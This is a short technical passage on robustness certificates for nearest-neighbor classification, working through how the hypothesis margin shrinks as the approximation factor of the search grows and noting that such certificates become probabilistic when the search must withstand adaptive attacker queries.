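With c = 1, meaning an exact search, the formula gives the hypothesis margin. For distances of 6 and 7, that margin is 0.5. The formula gives only 0.19 with c = 1.1, and it gives a negative number with c = 1.2, so there is no certificate in that case.

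This certificate also requires the search to succeed on every input the attacker tries. *Efficient Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search* (2026) defines a suitable guarantee: the probability that the search ever fails is at most δ, for any data set and any strategy for choosing queries based on earlier answers. A certificate that relies on such a search is probabilistic, even if the margin calculation is exact.
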